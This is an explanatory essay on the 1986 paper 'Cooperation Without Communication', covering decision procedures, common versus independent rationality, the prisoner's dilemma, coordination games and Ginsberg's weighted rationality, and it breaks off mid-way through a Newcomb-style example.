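# "Cooperation Without Communication" (1986) by Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein

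## The problem the paper set out to solve

"Cooperation Without Communication" is a short paper about how self-interested agents can coordinate when they cannot exchange messages. Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein wrote it at Stanford University and published it in August 1986 in the proceedings of the Fifth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They used "agent" to mean anything that chooses among actions, and had computer programs and robots in mind. They took their tools from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists usually ask which move is rational in a given game. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986) proposed to extend the definition of rationality "from individual actions to decision procedures". A decision procedure is a function that assigns to every game a legal move for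 the player who uses it. The proposal bears on the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known puzzle in which two players who each reason carefully about their own move end up with a result that both dislike.

### Agents built to help one another

The paper came out of distributed artificial intelligence, a young field in the early 1980s. Researchers in the field connected several problem-solving programs, often on separate machines, and looked for ways to make them work together on one problem. Much of the early work was what Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, calls task sharing or result sharing.

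The best-known scheme for task sharing was the contract net, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, demonstrated on a distributed sensing problem. A node that has a task it cannot do announces it. Nodes that could do the task can bid or decline, and the first node awards it to the most suitable bidder. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, called this negotiation, but it was a mild form, because they defined distributed problem solving as cooperative. As Durfee points out, the contracting approach generally assumes that any agent with the ability and the free time will gladly accept the work.

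Result sharing suited problems whose data is already spread across many places, such as tracking traffic over a wide area. Each node sees a small part of the problem, forms a partial answer and passes it on, and a complete answer should emerge after enough exchanges. *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) described a simulated network for studying this approach. Experimenters could vary how much knowledge the nodes had, how errors were distributed in their input data and how well the channels between them worked, then measure the progress of the problem solving. In *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, Corkill and Lesser let each node make its own local decisions, guided by a high-level strategic plan for cooperation. Nodes in such systems share information without requiring anything in return.

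This approach made sense because a single team built the whole network, wanted one good answer from it, and used several agents because they might be faster or more capable than one. An agent with interests of its own would have been a nuisance. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption", meaning that agents have identical or at least non-conflicting goals and so help one another whenever asked. They wrote that virtually everyone in the field assumed it. Even Michael Georgeff, whose agents had separate goals, assumed that those goals never directly opposed one another, and he aimed only to keep the agents from interfering with each other.

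Rosenschein and Genesereth argue for dropping the assumption because agents outside the laboratory will often work for different people. One of their examples is an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another secretary, automated or human. Each should represent its owner's wishes. Those wishes will differ (one owner likes mornings, say, and the other hates them), but both owners want the meeting to happen, so there is room for a compromise. A contract net does not allow for this mixture of conflict and common interest, because a secretary that grants every request serves its owner badly. They add that conflicts arise even when everyone shares a goal. Robots building a space station all want it built, but one may run low on fuel while another needs its help, and nobody can foresee every such clash.

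Durfee reports that some in the field disagreed, arguing that the agents are artificial, so their builders can give them common goals. That is a fair answer for a network with one owner, but it is much weaker for the two secretaries, whose owners never agreed on a common goal and may not trust each other's programmers. Durfee also observes that shared goals don't prevent disagreement, since specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing can all want a good, profitable car and still quarrel over how to make it.

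*Cooperation Without Communication* (1986) and the 1984 report that preceded it address the case in which agents can neither communicate nor make binding agreements. This is harder than the case in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, where agents can do both.

### Reading a payoff matrix

To study such encounters the three authors used the payoff matrix, a table giving what each player receives for every combination of moves. This is the first game in their 1984 report:

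| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 3/1 | 2/2 |
| **Row B** | 2/5 | 0/1 |

One player picks a row and the other, at the same time, picks a column. The cell where they meet shows the row player's payoff before the slash and the column player's after it. If the row player picks B and the column player picks the first column, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 5. Where both players would receive the same amount, the cell often shows a single number. The numbers represent how much each player values the outcome, all things considered, so they already include any concern for the other player. They ordinarily can't be compared between people, so a 3 for one player and a 1 for the other does not mean that the first is better off.

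The row player can choose a move by considering each column separately. If the column player picks the first column, the row player gets 3 from A and 2 from B. In the second column, the row player gets 2 from A and 0 from B. A is better either way, so the row player rejects B. This is dominance, which the authors call "case analysis". A player rejects a move because another move gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In symbols, let p(i, m, x) be the payoff to player i when i makes move m and everyone else makes the moves x. Player i rejects d if some other move c satisfies p(i, d, x) < p(i, c, x) for every possible x.

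The column player's choice is harder because neither column dominates. The second column is better against row A (2 rather than 1), but the first is far better against row B (5 rather than 1). However, the column player can put himself in the row player's place and see that the row player will reject row B. That leaves only row A, against which the second column is better, so both players get 2. The column player could get the 5 in the lower left only if the row player made a mistake.

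The two players have relied on different assumptions here. The column player assumed that the row player is rational. The row player assumed nothing of the kind, but he did assume that the column player's choice would stay the same whichever row he picked himself. In this report that assumption goes by the name independent behaviour; in its general form it concerns whole decision procedures, and the 1984 report calls it "unique rationality". It sounds too obvious to need stating. A second game, which Rosenschein and Genesereth use, shows what a player can still conclude without it:

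| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 1/4 | 0/5 |
| **Row B** | 3/2 | 2/7 |

The row player gets at most 1 from row A and at least 2 from row B. He should therefore choose B even if the column player moves at random, wants to harm him, or somehow reacts to his choice. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein call this stronger test "restricted case analysis". It needs no assumption about the other player, but few games pass it.

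### Two games that dominance handles badly

The prisoner's dilemma does not pass it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
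| **Cooperate** | 3/3 | 0/5 |
| **Defect** | 5/0 | 1/1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant choice for both players, and if both follow dominance they get 1 each. They would get 3 each if both cooperated, so the result is not Pareto optimal, meaning that it could be improved for one player without harming the other.

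Defecting may yield as little as 1 and cooperating as much as 3, so the stronger dominance test rules out neither move. The argument for defection therefore depends entirely on assuming independent behaviour, that is, on holding the other player's choice fixed while varying one's own. If two agents were certain to choose alike, the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0 would never occur, and the choice would be between 3 and 1.

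The best plan game looks much easier. Both players receive the same payoff in every cell, so they have no conflict of any kind:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 7 | 4 |
| **Row B** | 5 | 6 |

Both players should clearly choose A and collect 7, but dominance doesn't lead them there because neither has a move that is always better. For the row player, A is better if the column player picks A (7 rather than 5), and B is better if the column player picks B (6 rather than 4). For the column player, A is better against row A (7 rather than 4), and B is better against row B (6 rather than 5). Neither player can therefore rule out a move by the other, as the column player did in the first game. If both instead choose the move with the best guaranteed minimum, the row player picks B and the column player picks A, each of which guarantees at least 5. They end up in the lower left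 with exactly 5 each, less than if they had both chosen A or both chosen B.

Game theorists had not worried much about this. Rosenschein and Genesereth quote Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, whose catalogue of two-by-two games assumes, as a matter of common sense, that players will choose the outstanding outcome in a game like this one. They also quote Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who concede in a standard textbook that the term "rational" is "far from precise". An appeal to common sense may be enough for someone describing how people play, but Rosenschein and Genesereth wanted to build agents whose behaviour they could prove rational, and a program has no common sense unless someone writes it in. They therefore wanted to know exactly which assumptions about the other player lead to the 7.

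Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein remark in passing, without proof, that common knowledge of rationality would be enough (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). If being rational means only that a player never makes a dominated move, it is hard to see how a proof would go, because this game has no dominated moves to rule out. Something further has to connect one player's choice with the other's.

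### The texts, their authors and their reception

Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein worked on these questions in several texts that overlap in content but differ in vocabulary. The first, also titled "Cooperation Without Communication", appeared in September 1984 as report HPP-84-36 of Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project. The same three wrote a companion report, "Solving the Prisoner's Dilemma" (HPP-84-41). Rosenschein and Genesereth explain that the two reports handle the best plan game differently. HPP-84-36 relies on "common rationality", the assumption that all players use the same rational procedure, while HPP-84-41 relies on "informed rationality", under which each player assumes that the others will respond rationally to whatever move he makes. *Deals Among Rational Agents* followed as a report in December 1984 and as a conference paper in August 1985.

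Working alone, Ginsberg pursued the idea of judging whole procedures in "Decision Procedures", a report of May 1985. Rosenschein presented his own share of the work in his doctoral thesis, *Rational interaction*, which sets out a hierarchy of assumptions an agent can make about others' rationality and the consequences of each. The thesis dates from 1985, although Rosenschein later gave its year as 1986. The AAAI paper of August 1986 is on pages 51 to 57 of the proceedings. Alan Bond and Les Gasser reprinted it in 1988 in *Readings in Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, on pages 220 to 226, directly before *Deals Among Rational Agents*.

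Genesereth was on Stanford's computer science faculty, and Rosenschein was a doctoral student there. Ginsberg wrote his own report and also helped his two colleagues with the work on deals, for which they thank him. Rosenschein moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he spent his career studying encounters between self-interested programs and wrote the book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) with Gilad Zlotkin.

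The 1986 paper has had a steady but modest readership. Scopus, a citation database, lists 79 citations of the conference version of *Cooperation Without Communication*. Another index lists 219 citations of the 1988 reprint, including Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multiagent systems and a survey of cooperative mobile robots. Durfee's 1992 survey credits Rosenschein and his colleagues with the idea that an agent tempted to make a nasty move might reason that the others are just like itself, conclude that all will act alike, and so cooperate.

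Rosenschein himself leaves the 1986 paper out of an account of his early research on a Hebrew University web page. He says there that his group was the first in artificial intelligence to use game theory to analyse encounters between agents, and he names *Deals Among Rational Agents* as the first article to do so. *Deals* did appear at a conference before the 1986 paper, but the report of September 1984 used payoff matrices three months before *Deals* was issued as a report, and *Deals* is presented as a generalisation of that earlier work. Rosenschein did include the 1986 paper in the reference list of *Multiagent Systems, and the Search for Appropriate Foundations*, the talk he gave in 2013 on receiving an award for his research on autonomous agents.

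## Two games solved by assuming a shared decision procedure

### When a procedure counts as irrational

The 1984 report gives each player i a decision procedure D_i, and D_i(g) is the move that the procedure selects in game g. One procedure therefore settles what the player does in the prisoner's dilemma, in the best plan game and in every other game he might meet. What player i receives in g by using D_i is pay(i, D_i, g). The procedure D_i is irrational if there is some other procedure C_i for which

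- pay(i, C_i, g) ≥ pay(i, D_i, g) in every game g, and
- pay(i, C_i, g) > pay(i, D_i, g) in at least one game g.

A procedure is rational if it has no such rival.

The test compares the two procedures one game at a time and never adds up gains and losses, so D_i doesn't fail just because a rival earns a thousand more in one game and one less in another. Many procedures can pass, and they may choose different moves in the same game. But a single bad move is enough for D_i to fail, because C_i can be a copy of D_i with that one move corrected. The proofs below all work this way.

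The notation leaves something out, though. A player's payoff depends on what everyone does, yet pay(i, C_i, g) mentions only his own procedure. To work it out, one has to know what the other players would do if player i used C_i, and the definition is silent on that. The 1984 report lists four assumptions that a player might make about the others:

- **Minimal rationality** places no restriction on them. They may be moving at random.
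- **Separate rationality** takes them to be rational, but leaves open how their behaviour might vary with his.
- **Unique rationality** is independent behaviour: if he changes his procedure, theirs stay as they were.
- **Common rationality** takes all the players to be using the same procedure, and that procedure to be rational. Common behaviour is the first half of this, without the claim that the procedure is rational.

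Unique and common rationality contradict each other. Suppose a player considers switching from procedure D to a different procedure C. Under unique rationality, his opponents would keep using whatever procedures they used before, but under common rationality they would use C too. A player who has adopted one assumption therefore cannot use a theorem that needs the other.

### Dominance needs independent behaviour

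Suppose that in some game g move c dominates move d for player i, so that p(i, d, x) < p(i, c, x) for every combination x of the others' moves. The dominance theorem holds that, given independent behaviour, a rational procedure never selects d in g. It can be proved in five steps:

1. Suppose that D_i does select d in g.
2. Let C_i select c in g and agree with D_i in every other game.
3. In those other games player i makes the same move under either procedure. By independent behaviour the others do too, so his payoffs are the same.
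4. In g the others make some combination of moves x. By independent behaviour they make the same x whether he uses D_i or C_i, so his payoff rises from p(i, d, x) to p(i, c, x).
5. C_i therefore pays at least as much everywhere and more in g, which makes D_i irrational.

The proof uses independent behaviour twice, in the familiar way in step 4 and less obviously in step 3. If the others could find out that player i defects in g, and punished him for it in some other game h, then C_i would do better than D_i in g but worse in h. Neither procedure would then show the other to be irrational, even though d is a dominated move. Judging whole procedures therefore requires more independence than judging single moves, because what a player does in one game must not affect how the others treat him in other games.

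The same reasoning shows that, under independent behaviour, D_i is rational exactly when it selects a best reply to the others' moves in every game. If it failed to select a best reply in some game, C_i could choose one instead. If all the players have rational procedures, every game therefore ends in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

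In the best plan game, two players who use rational procedures and behave independently aren't guaranteed 7 each. Both choosing A, which gives them 7 each, is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing B, which gives them 6 each, because either player would get less by switching to A alone.

Common knowledge of rationality does not solve the best plan game either. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a defence of game theorists' work on that idea, cites a result that Bernheim and Pearce established separately in 1984: if rationality is common knowledge, players will choose moves that survive the repeated removal of dominated ones. The best plan game has no dominated moves, so all four cells survive. Even the payoff of 4 is possible, because the row player can pick A expecting the column player to pick A, while the column player picks B expecting the row player to pick B. Each has then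 replied sensibly to a mistaken expectation. On this standard account, Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein were wrong to remark that common knowledge of rationality would be enough.

### What it means to use the same procedure

The assumption of common behaviour solves this problem, but when the two players face different choices, the meaning of "the same procedure" is not obvious. They can't simply make the same move, because the rows and columns may stand for different actions.

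A procedure, however, covers every game, including each game's mirror image. Let g′ be the two-player game g with the positions swapped, so that the row player has the moves and payoffs that belonged to the column player. If both players use D, the row player of g makes the move D(g), and the column player, who sees the game as g′, makes the move D(g′). These moves can differ even though the procedure is the same, just as two drivers following the same highway code act differently at a junction where only one of them has a stop sign.

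If g is symmetric, meaning that swapping the players leaves it unchanged, then g and g′ are the same game and D must give both players the same move. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, but the best plan game is not, because swapping the players exchanges its two lower payoffs, 4 and 5.

A player who judges D by its results in all games has to count both g and g′. In g′ he receives what the column player receives in g, so a change to D affects him twice, once in each role.

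### Coordination in the best plan game

The coordination theorem states that, under common behaviour, a rational procedure reaches the best plan whenever a game has one. Suppose that procedure D leads the players to some other cell of the best plan game, so that each gets 6 or less. Let C be a procedure that agrees with D everywhere except in this game and its mirror image, where C selects the moves that make up the best plan. By common behaviour, if one player uses C, the other does too, so both get 7 in this game and in its mirror image. Payoffs in all other games are the same as under D. D is therefore irrational, because C does at least as well in every game and better in this one.

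C must be a single procedure that can play either row or column, so in a symmetric game both players must make the same move. The theorem still holds, because a best plan in a symmetric game never requires different moves. If row A with column B were best for both players, then by symmetry row B with column A would be equally good, but the definition of a best plan game allows only one best plan.

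The correction to D is as small as in the dominance proof, but it now changes both players' moves. With independent behaviour, the row player could only ask whether A was better against the column the other player was going to pick. The question under common behaviour is which pair of moves a shared procedure should select, and the answer is obvious in a game without conflict.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

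Almost the same argument solves the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players use a procedure D that defects in this game, so each gets 1. Let C be a procedure that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and agrees with D in every other game. If one player switches to C, the other does too, and each gets 3. D is therefore irrational, and a rational shared procedure cooperates. The payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator is irrelevant because no shared procedure can make one player defect while the other cooperates in a symmetric game.

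The cooperation theorem in the 1984 report is more general, and its conclusion is weaker than its name suggests. Suppose that every player would do better if all of them made a good move than if all of them made a bad one. The theorem then states that, under common behaviour, at least one player avoids the bad move. It doesn't promise that everyone will. That stronger conclusion follows only when the game is symmetric, since players who must all move alike will all avoid the bad move if one of them does. (In some symmetric games the players would do better still by making different moves, which a shared procedure cannot arrange.)

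A prisoner's dilemma with unequal stakes shows the difference:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4 | 0/6 |
| **Defect** | 5/0 | 1/2 |

Defection still dominates for both players, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A shared procedure that makes both defect is irrational, because it gives them 1 and 2, while one that makes both cooperate gives them 3 and 4. A procedure that cooperates as the row player and defects as the column player gives the row player 0 and the column player 6. Making the column player cooperate too would raise the row player's payoff to 3 but lower the column player's to 4. Because that change makes one role worse off, the lopsided procedure passes the test. The outcome satisfies the theorem even though the column player exploits the row player's cooperation.

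One could remove this result by adding to the definition the assumption that a player is equally likely to be in either role and cares about his average payoff. Mutual cooperation averages 3.5 here, while the lopsided procedure averages 3.

### Why common behaviour does not rule out sacrifice

Restricted case analysis rejects a move whose best payoff is below another move's worst. In a single game, it needs no assumption about the other players, but it doesn't extend to procedures under common behaviour.

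A game from earlier in the discussion, with one payoff changed, provides a counterexample. The upper right cell was 0/5 and is now 0/9:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 1/4 | 0/9 |
| **Row B** | 3/2 | 2/7 |

Restricted case analysis still rules out row A, because the change affects only the column player's payoff. If both players use a procedure D that selects row A for the row player and the second column for the column player, the row player gets 0 and the column player gets 9.

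Proving D irrational requires a shared procedure that gives at least as high a payoff as D in both positions and a higher payoff in one. Switching to row B with the second column raises the row player's payoff from 0 to 2 but lowers the column player's from 9 to 7. The two remaining cells give the column player even less, 4 or 2. No alternative meets the requirement, so D is not irrational, even though it has the row player choose a move whose every payoff is lower than every payoff from his other move. The row player loses 2 this way, but he recovers it when he plays the mirror image of the game, where the other player makes the sacrifice and he receives the 9.

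The 1984 report leaves altruism open in this sense. Common behaviour does not require a player to give something up for the other's benefit, since a procedure that selects row B with the second column is also rational. But the test can't rule out the sacrifice, because whoever uses the procedure benefits from it when in the other player's position. The test also doesn't determine how large a sacrifice is worth making. If the upper right cell were 0/7.01, the row player would be giving up 2 so that the column player could gain 0.01, and D would still pass.

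With the original payoff of 5 in that cell, common behaviour does rule out row A, but for a different reason. Row B with the second column gives payoffs of 2/7, which is more for both players than either cell in row A. This suggests that in a two-player game that is not symmetric, a shared procedure is rational exactly when it leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. If another cell were better for one player and no worse for the other, a corrected procedure could select it. If there is no such cell, every correction lowers the player's payoff in one of the two seats. In a symmetric game, the procedure can reach only cells where both players make the same move, and a rational procedure picks the best of those.

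That rule explains the theorems and their limits. The best plan game has a single Pareto optimal cell, so a shared rational procedure must reach it. The unequal prisoner's dilemma has three Pareto optimal cells, and the theorem excludes only the fourth cell. Common behaviour rules out outcomes that are not Pareto optimal, but it gives no reason to prefer a fair outcome when several are Pareto optimal and favour different players.

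### From actions to procedures in 1986

*Cooperation Without Communication* (1986) presents these ideas in a different order and with different terms. According to its abstract, it examines constraints on the actions of agents who can't communicate, and how those constraints affect the agents' "derived utility", meaning what they end up receiving. It defines and analyses "basic rationality", considers several assumptions about independence, and then argues for moving from individual actions to decision procedures. So the 1986 paper treats the move to procedures as an extension whose advantages it has to show, whereas the theorems of the 1984 report concern procedures throughout.

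Judging procedures does not by itself produce cooperation. When the players behave independently, the test for procedures leads to defection, just as dominance does. Judging procedures is also not strictly necessary in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where two players who were certain to choose alike could cooperate without considering any other game.

When a game is not symmetric, common behaviour has to be defined by a shared procedure, because "we will make the same move" no longer has a clear meaning. Defined this way, it can apply to the best plan game, where the lower payoffs are unequal, and to pairs of agents with entirely different jobs. However, a player must now judge each move together with the moves he would make in the other player's position, which makes the sacrifices possible again.

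### Does one player's choice change the other's?

The main objection to common behaviour is that even if both players use D, it doesn't follow that if one of them had used C, the other would have too. According to this objection, decision procedures are like two copies of a book, which contain the same text, but tearing a page out of one leaves the other whole. The proofs of coordination and cooperation require that if one player had used C, the other would have as well.

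The economist Ken Binmore is a prominent critic of such arguments from symmetry. He accepts that rational players in identical positions will act alike, but he argues that this conclusion can be reached only after each player has compared all his possible moves, including defecting while the other cooperates. Ruling out the unequal outcomes before that comparison uses the conclusion as a premise. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* similarly accepts that the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma will clearly be symmetric, but attributes the paradox of cooperation to confusing the conclusions of an analysis with assumptions about behaviour. Mutual defection is also symmetric, so knowing that they will both act alike doesn't tell the players which move to choose.

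This objection seems right for a player who is already in the game and deciding on his own. The theorems still hold, because they are conditional on common behaviour. But the objection shows that common behaviour is a claim about what would happen if someone changed procedure, and that finding two identical agents is not enough to establish it.

The best reply is that the designer makes the choice, not the agent. A designer who gives every agent the same procedure chooses for all of them at once. In a symmetric game, she can't produce an agent that defects against a cooperator, so she must choose between 3 each if they all play C and 1 each if they all play D. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein wanted to know how to build agents, so this is a natural way to read the assumption.

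How much the reply achieves depends on who the agents work for. If one owner has all of them, she could give them a common goal, and the prisoner's dilemma would not arise. If two designers each build one agent for their own client, the designers themselves face a prisoner's dilemma. Building a defector is the dominant choice for each designer, and nothing links her decision to her rival's.

The reply works best in a case between these, where one supplier sells the same automated secretary to many customers whose interests conflict. The secretaries share a decision procedure but not a goal, and the supplier has good reason to make them cooperate. But the supplier must also be able to stop customers from altering their copies to defect, because a customer who did so would get a payoff of 5 each time his secretary met an unaltered one.

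## Games in which a shared procedure fails or needs more information

### Two equally good plans

The coordination theorem covers games with a single best plan. Two robots that have to divide two jobs between them have two equally good plans. Suppose that each gets 2 if they choose different jobs, and −1 if they choose the same job and get in each other's way:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | −1 | 2 |
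| **Job B** | 2 | −1 |

The game is symmetric, so a shared procedure must give both robots the same move, and they get −1 each whether they both take job A or both take job B. Two robots with different procedures, one always taking job A and the other job B, would get 2 each. Common behaviour therefore guarantees the worst result, even though the robots have no conflict of interest.

The game is also a counterexample to the 1984 report's cooperation theorem, which excludes any joint move (one move for each player) if another would give every player more. The robots get −1 each if both take job A and 2 each if they split the jobs, so the theorem excludes both taking A. It excludes both taking B for the same reason. But a shared procedure can produce only these two results.

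The proof fails where it replaces a procedure D, which sends both robots to job A, with a procedure C, which sends one robot to A and the other to B. No single procedure can send the robots to different jobs in a symmetric game. The proof works in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do the same thing in the better joint move.

By December 1984, Rosenschein and Genesereth had described the general result as desirable but impossible to prove without communication. They wrote that when several plans are equally good, players need to exchange at least a minimal message to settle on one.

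Randomness would help only a little. If each robot tossed its own coin, they would choose different jobs half the time and average 0.5 each, and no other odds would give a shared procedure a higher average. But a decision procedure in the 1984 sense can't toss coins, because it assigns a definite move to each game.

### Telling the players apart

In his 1985 report "Decision Procedures", Ginsberg addresses this problem by requiring that games be disambiguated, so that the players are never undecided between equally good plans. He distinguishes local disambiguation, which concerns a single game, from global disambiguation, which concerns all the games a procedure covers.

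The two robots must know which of them is which and agree on which one follows which plan. Rosenschein and Genesereth give an example of a rule that does both: the agent with the lowest name performs the lowest-ordered action. If the robots are called 12 and 40, robot 12 takes job A and robot 40 takes job B. They can share this procedure because having the lower name is now part of robot 12's game, so robot 40 faces a different one. The rule therefore provides the corrected procedure C that the cooperation theorem needed.

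The rule requires each robot to know the other's name, and both to list the jobs in the same order. The robots must get this small amount of information from a message or from a designer who supplied it in advance. Rosenschein later worked on a related problem with Sarit Kraus and Maeir Fenster. His Hebrew University page lists their 1995 paper on coordinating without communication by using focal points, which are options that stand out enough for separate agents to pick the same one. The two robots, however, need to choose different jobs, and if job A stood out to both of them, they would both take it.

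### Binding offers and an arbiter

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth allow communication and promises. Each agent announces a move and, at the same time, a list of the joint moves it would accept, called an offer group. A joint move on every list is a deal. If there are several deals, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out their parts of the deal. If there is no deal, each agent makes the move it announced.

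In the game with two jobs, both robots list the two plans that split the jobs and leave out the two collisions. The arbiter picks one of the plans, and each robot gets 2. This works even if the robots are identical, because the arbiter makes the choice that they could not make themselves.

The same mechanism produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player lists the outcome in which he defects against a cooperator, which would give him 5, and mutual cooperation, which would give him 3. He leaves out the outcome in which he cooperates against a defector and gets 0. He also leaves out mutual defection, which would give him 1. Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that an agent who accepts a given payoff also accepts any higher one, so an opponent who would accept 1 from mutual defection would also accept 3 from mutual cooperation. Adding mutual defection to the list could therefore only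 give the arbiter a chance to pick it instead of mutual cooperation. The other player reasons in the same way, so mutual cooperation is the only deal on both lists. Neither player can do better by holding out for the 5, because a rational opponent won't accept 0.

This argument assumes that each player treats the other's list of offers as fixed, which is independent behaviour applied to offers, and expects the other to be rational. It needs both assumptions, but not common behaviour. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagine a perverse opponent who accepts a player's favourite deal only if the player has also offered a poor one. Against such an opponent, the poor offer could be worth making.

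The mechanism works less well in the game of chicken. A player gets 5 by standing firm against one who yields and 2 by yielding to one who stands firm, and both get 3 if both yield. If both players accept any deal that gives them at least 2, the arbiter has three deals to choose from, and each player gets 3.33 on average, more than the 3 they would get if both insisted on at least 3. But a player who expects his opponent to settle for 2 does best by listing only the deal that gives him 5, and if both do this, there is no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth note that this resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

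Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein propose package offers as one remedy. A player offers the two unequal outcomes together, and the offer counts only if the other player makes exactly the same one, so neither can accept the favourable half alone. They also consider assuming that the players are "similar bargainers" who set the same minimum payoff. This reintroduces an assumption close to common behaviour, applied to offers, and they admit that it requires comparing payoffs between players.

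Ginsberg had a more basic doubt about how anyone would enforce the promises. Two players who have agreed to cooperate are still in a prisoner's dilemma when the time comes to act, since each would get 5 by breaking his word while the other kept his. The agreement changes nothing unless someone can punish a player for breaking it or prevent him from doing so. The two robots need only the arbiter's announcement, not enforcement, because a robot that ignored the plan would get −1 instead of 2. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement as well, and agents that work for different owners may have nobody to provide it.

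### Two processors and one accelerator

Even when the players can tell themselves apart, the test of rationality in the 1984 report often leaves several outcomes standing. Ginsberg's example is a pair of processors that could both use a single accelerator. The first processor needs 6 units of time for its job without the accelerator and 2 with it. The second needs 4 without it and 1 with it. If both ask for the accelerator, neither gets it. The table gives times, so lower numbers are better:

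| | Second asks | Second does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **First asks** | 6/4 | 2/4 |
| **First does not ask** | 6/1 | 6/4 |

Asking never slows a processor down, whatever the other does, and sometimes saves it time. If both therefore ask, they take 6 and 4, the same as without the accelerator. A shared procedure can avoid this by having only one of them ask, but the 1984 test can't determine which. Changing from times of 2 and 4 to times of 6 and 1 helps the second processor but hurts the first, so neither outcome makes the other irrational.

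Ginsberg therefore gives every game g a weight w(g) for how likely the player is to meet it. The value of a procedure D to player i is then the weighted sum of his payoffs in all the games:

value of D = Σ w(g) × pay(i, D, g)

A procedure is globally rational if no other procedure has a higher value. This definition permits a small loss in one game in exchange for a large gain in another, which the 1984 test never allowed.

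Suppose a processor is equally likely to be in either position. Its average time is then half the total for the two jobs, so the best shared procedure is the one that minimizes this total. If only the first processor asks, the total is 2 + 4 = 6. If only the second asks, it is 6 + 1 = 7. If both ask or neither does, it is 10. The first processor should therefore ask and the second should not, because the accelerator saves 4 units of time on the first job and only 3 on the second. Each processor can work this out without a message, as long as it knows the times for both jobs.

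The answer changes if the first processor can wait for the accelerator. The second processor uses it first and finishes at time 1, then the first uses it for 2 and finishes at time 3, for a total of 4. The second processor should therefore request the accelerator while the first waits. This remains true if the second processor can also wait, because if the first went ahead, they would finish at times 2 and 3, for a total of 5. The accelerator still saves more time on the first job, but the second job now goes first because it occupies the accelerator for less time.

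Adding times is fairly uncontroversial, because a unit of time is the same length for both processors. Payoffs in general are harder to add. Rosenschein and Genesereth call it reasonable to sum an agent's payoffs over a fixed series of games, but concede that utility theory does not justify it. Ginsberg's rule always requires such sums, and when a player takes both positions into account, the sum includes payoffs that currently belong to the other player.

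### A prisoner's dilemma that is almost symmetric

With equal weights for the two roles, global rationality favours mutual cooperation in the unequal prisoner's dilemma that the 1984 test left open. But this depends on the size of the temptation to defect. The following game is not one of Ginsberg's; it applies his rule to a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to about 7:

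| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/3 | 0/7 |
| **Defect** | 7.01/0 | 1/1 |

If the 7.01 were exactly 7, the game would be symmetric, and a shared procedure would have to give both players the same move. Both would cooperate and get 3 each. The extra 0.01 distinguishes the two positions, so the procedure can give them different moves. The payoffs total 6 if both players cooperate, 7 if only the column player defects, and 7.01 if only the row player defects. With equal weights, the rule therefore makes the row player defect and the column player cooperate. A change of 0.01 in the row player's payoff has cut the column player's payoff from 3 to 0. If the extra 0.01 belonged to the column player instead, the column player would defect and the row player would get 0.

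In a prisoner's dilemma, the rule is unstable only when the two payoffs from one-sided defection add up to more than twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. With a temptation payoff of 5, they total only 5, so mutual cooperation stays best after any tiny change. Studies of repeated prisoner's dilemmas usually exclude the unstable games, because players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

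A player who expects to be in both roles equally often has reason to accept the result, because he averages about 3.5 instead of 3. In a single encounter, though, the player in the worse role gets no compensation. The prescription can also fail if the players see the payoffs slightly differently, because if each believes the extra 0.01 is his own, both defect and get 1.

Labels have the same effect as the extra 0.01. Names let the two robots split their jobs, but in a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 7, they would also let a shared procedure make the agent with the higher name cooperate while the other defects. If the names are permanent, the agent with the higher name is always exploited, so it has no reason to give the two roles equal weight.

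### Predicting the other player

So far, the other players' procedures have either stayed fixed or changed in step with the player's own. Ginsberg also considers a player whose behaviour depends on another's in a different way, using a version of Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor forecasts what the player will choose and sets out the prizes accordingly before the player chooses.

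An alien offers a player two envelopes, one containing some number of dollars and the other the same number of cents. The player may keep one. The alien predicted the choice beforehand, and put 1 dollar and 1 cent in the envelopes if he expected the player to take the dollars, or 1,000 of each if he expected the player to take the cents:

| | Alien puts in 1 of each | Alien puts in 1,000 of each |
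|---|---|---|
| **Take the dollars** | $1 | $1,000 |
| **Take the cents** | $0.01 | $10 |

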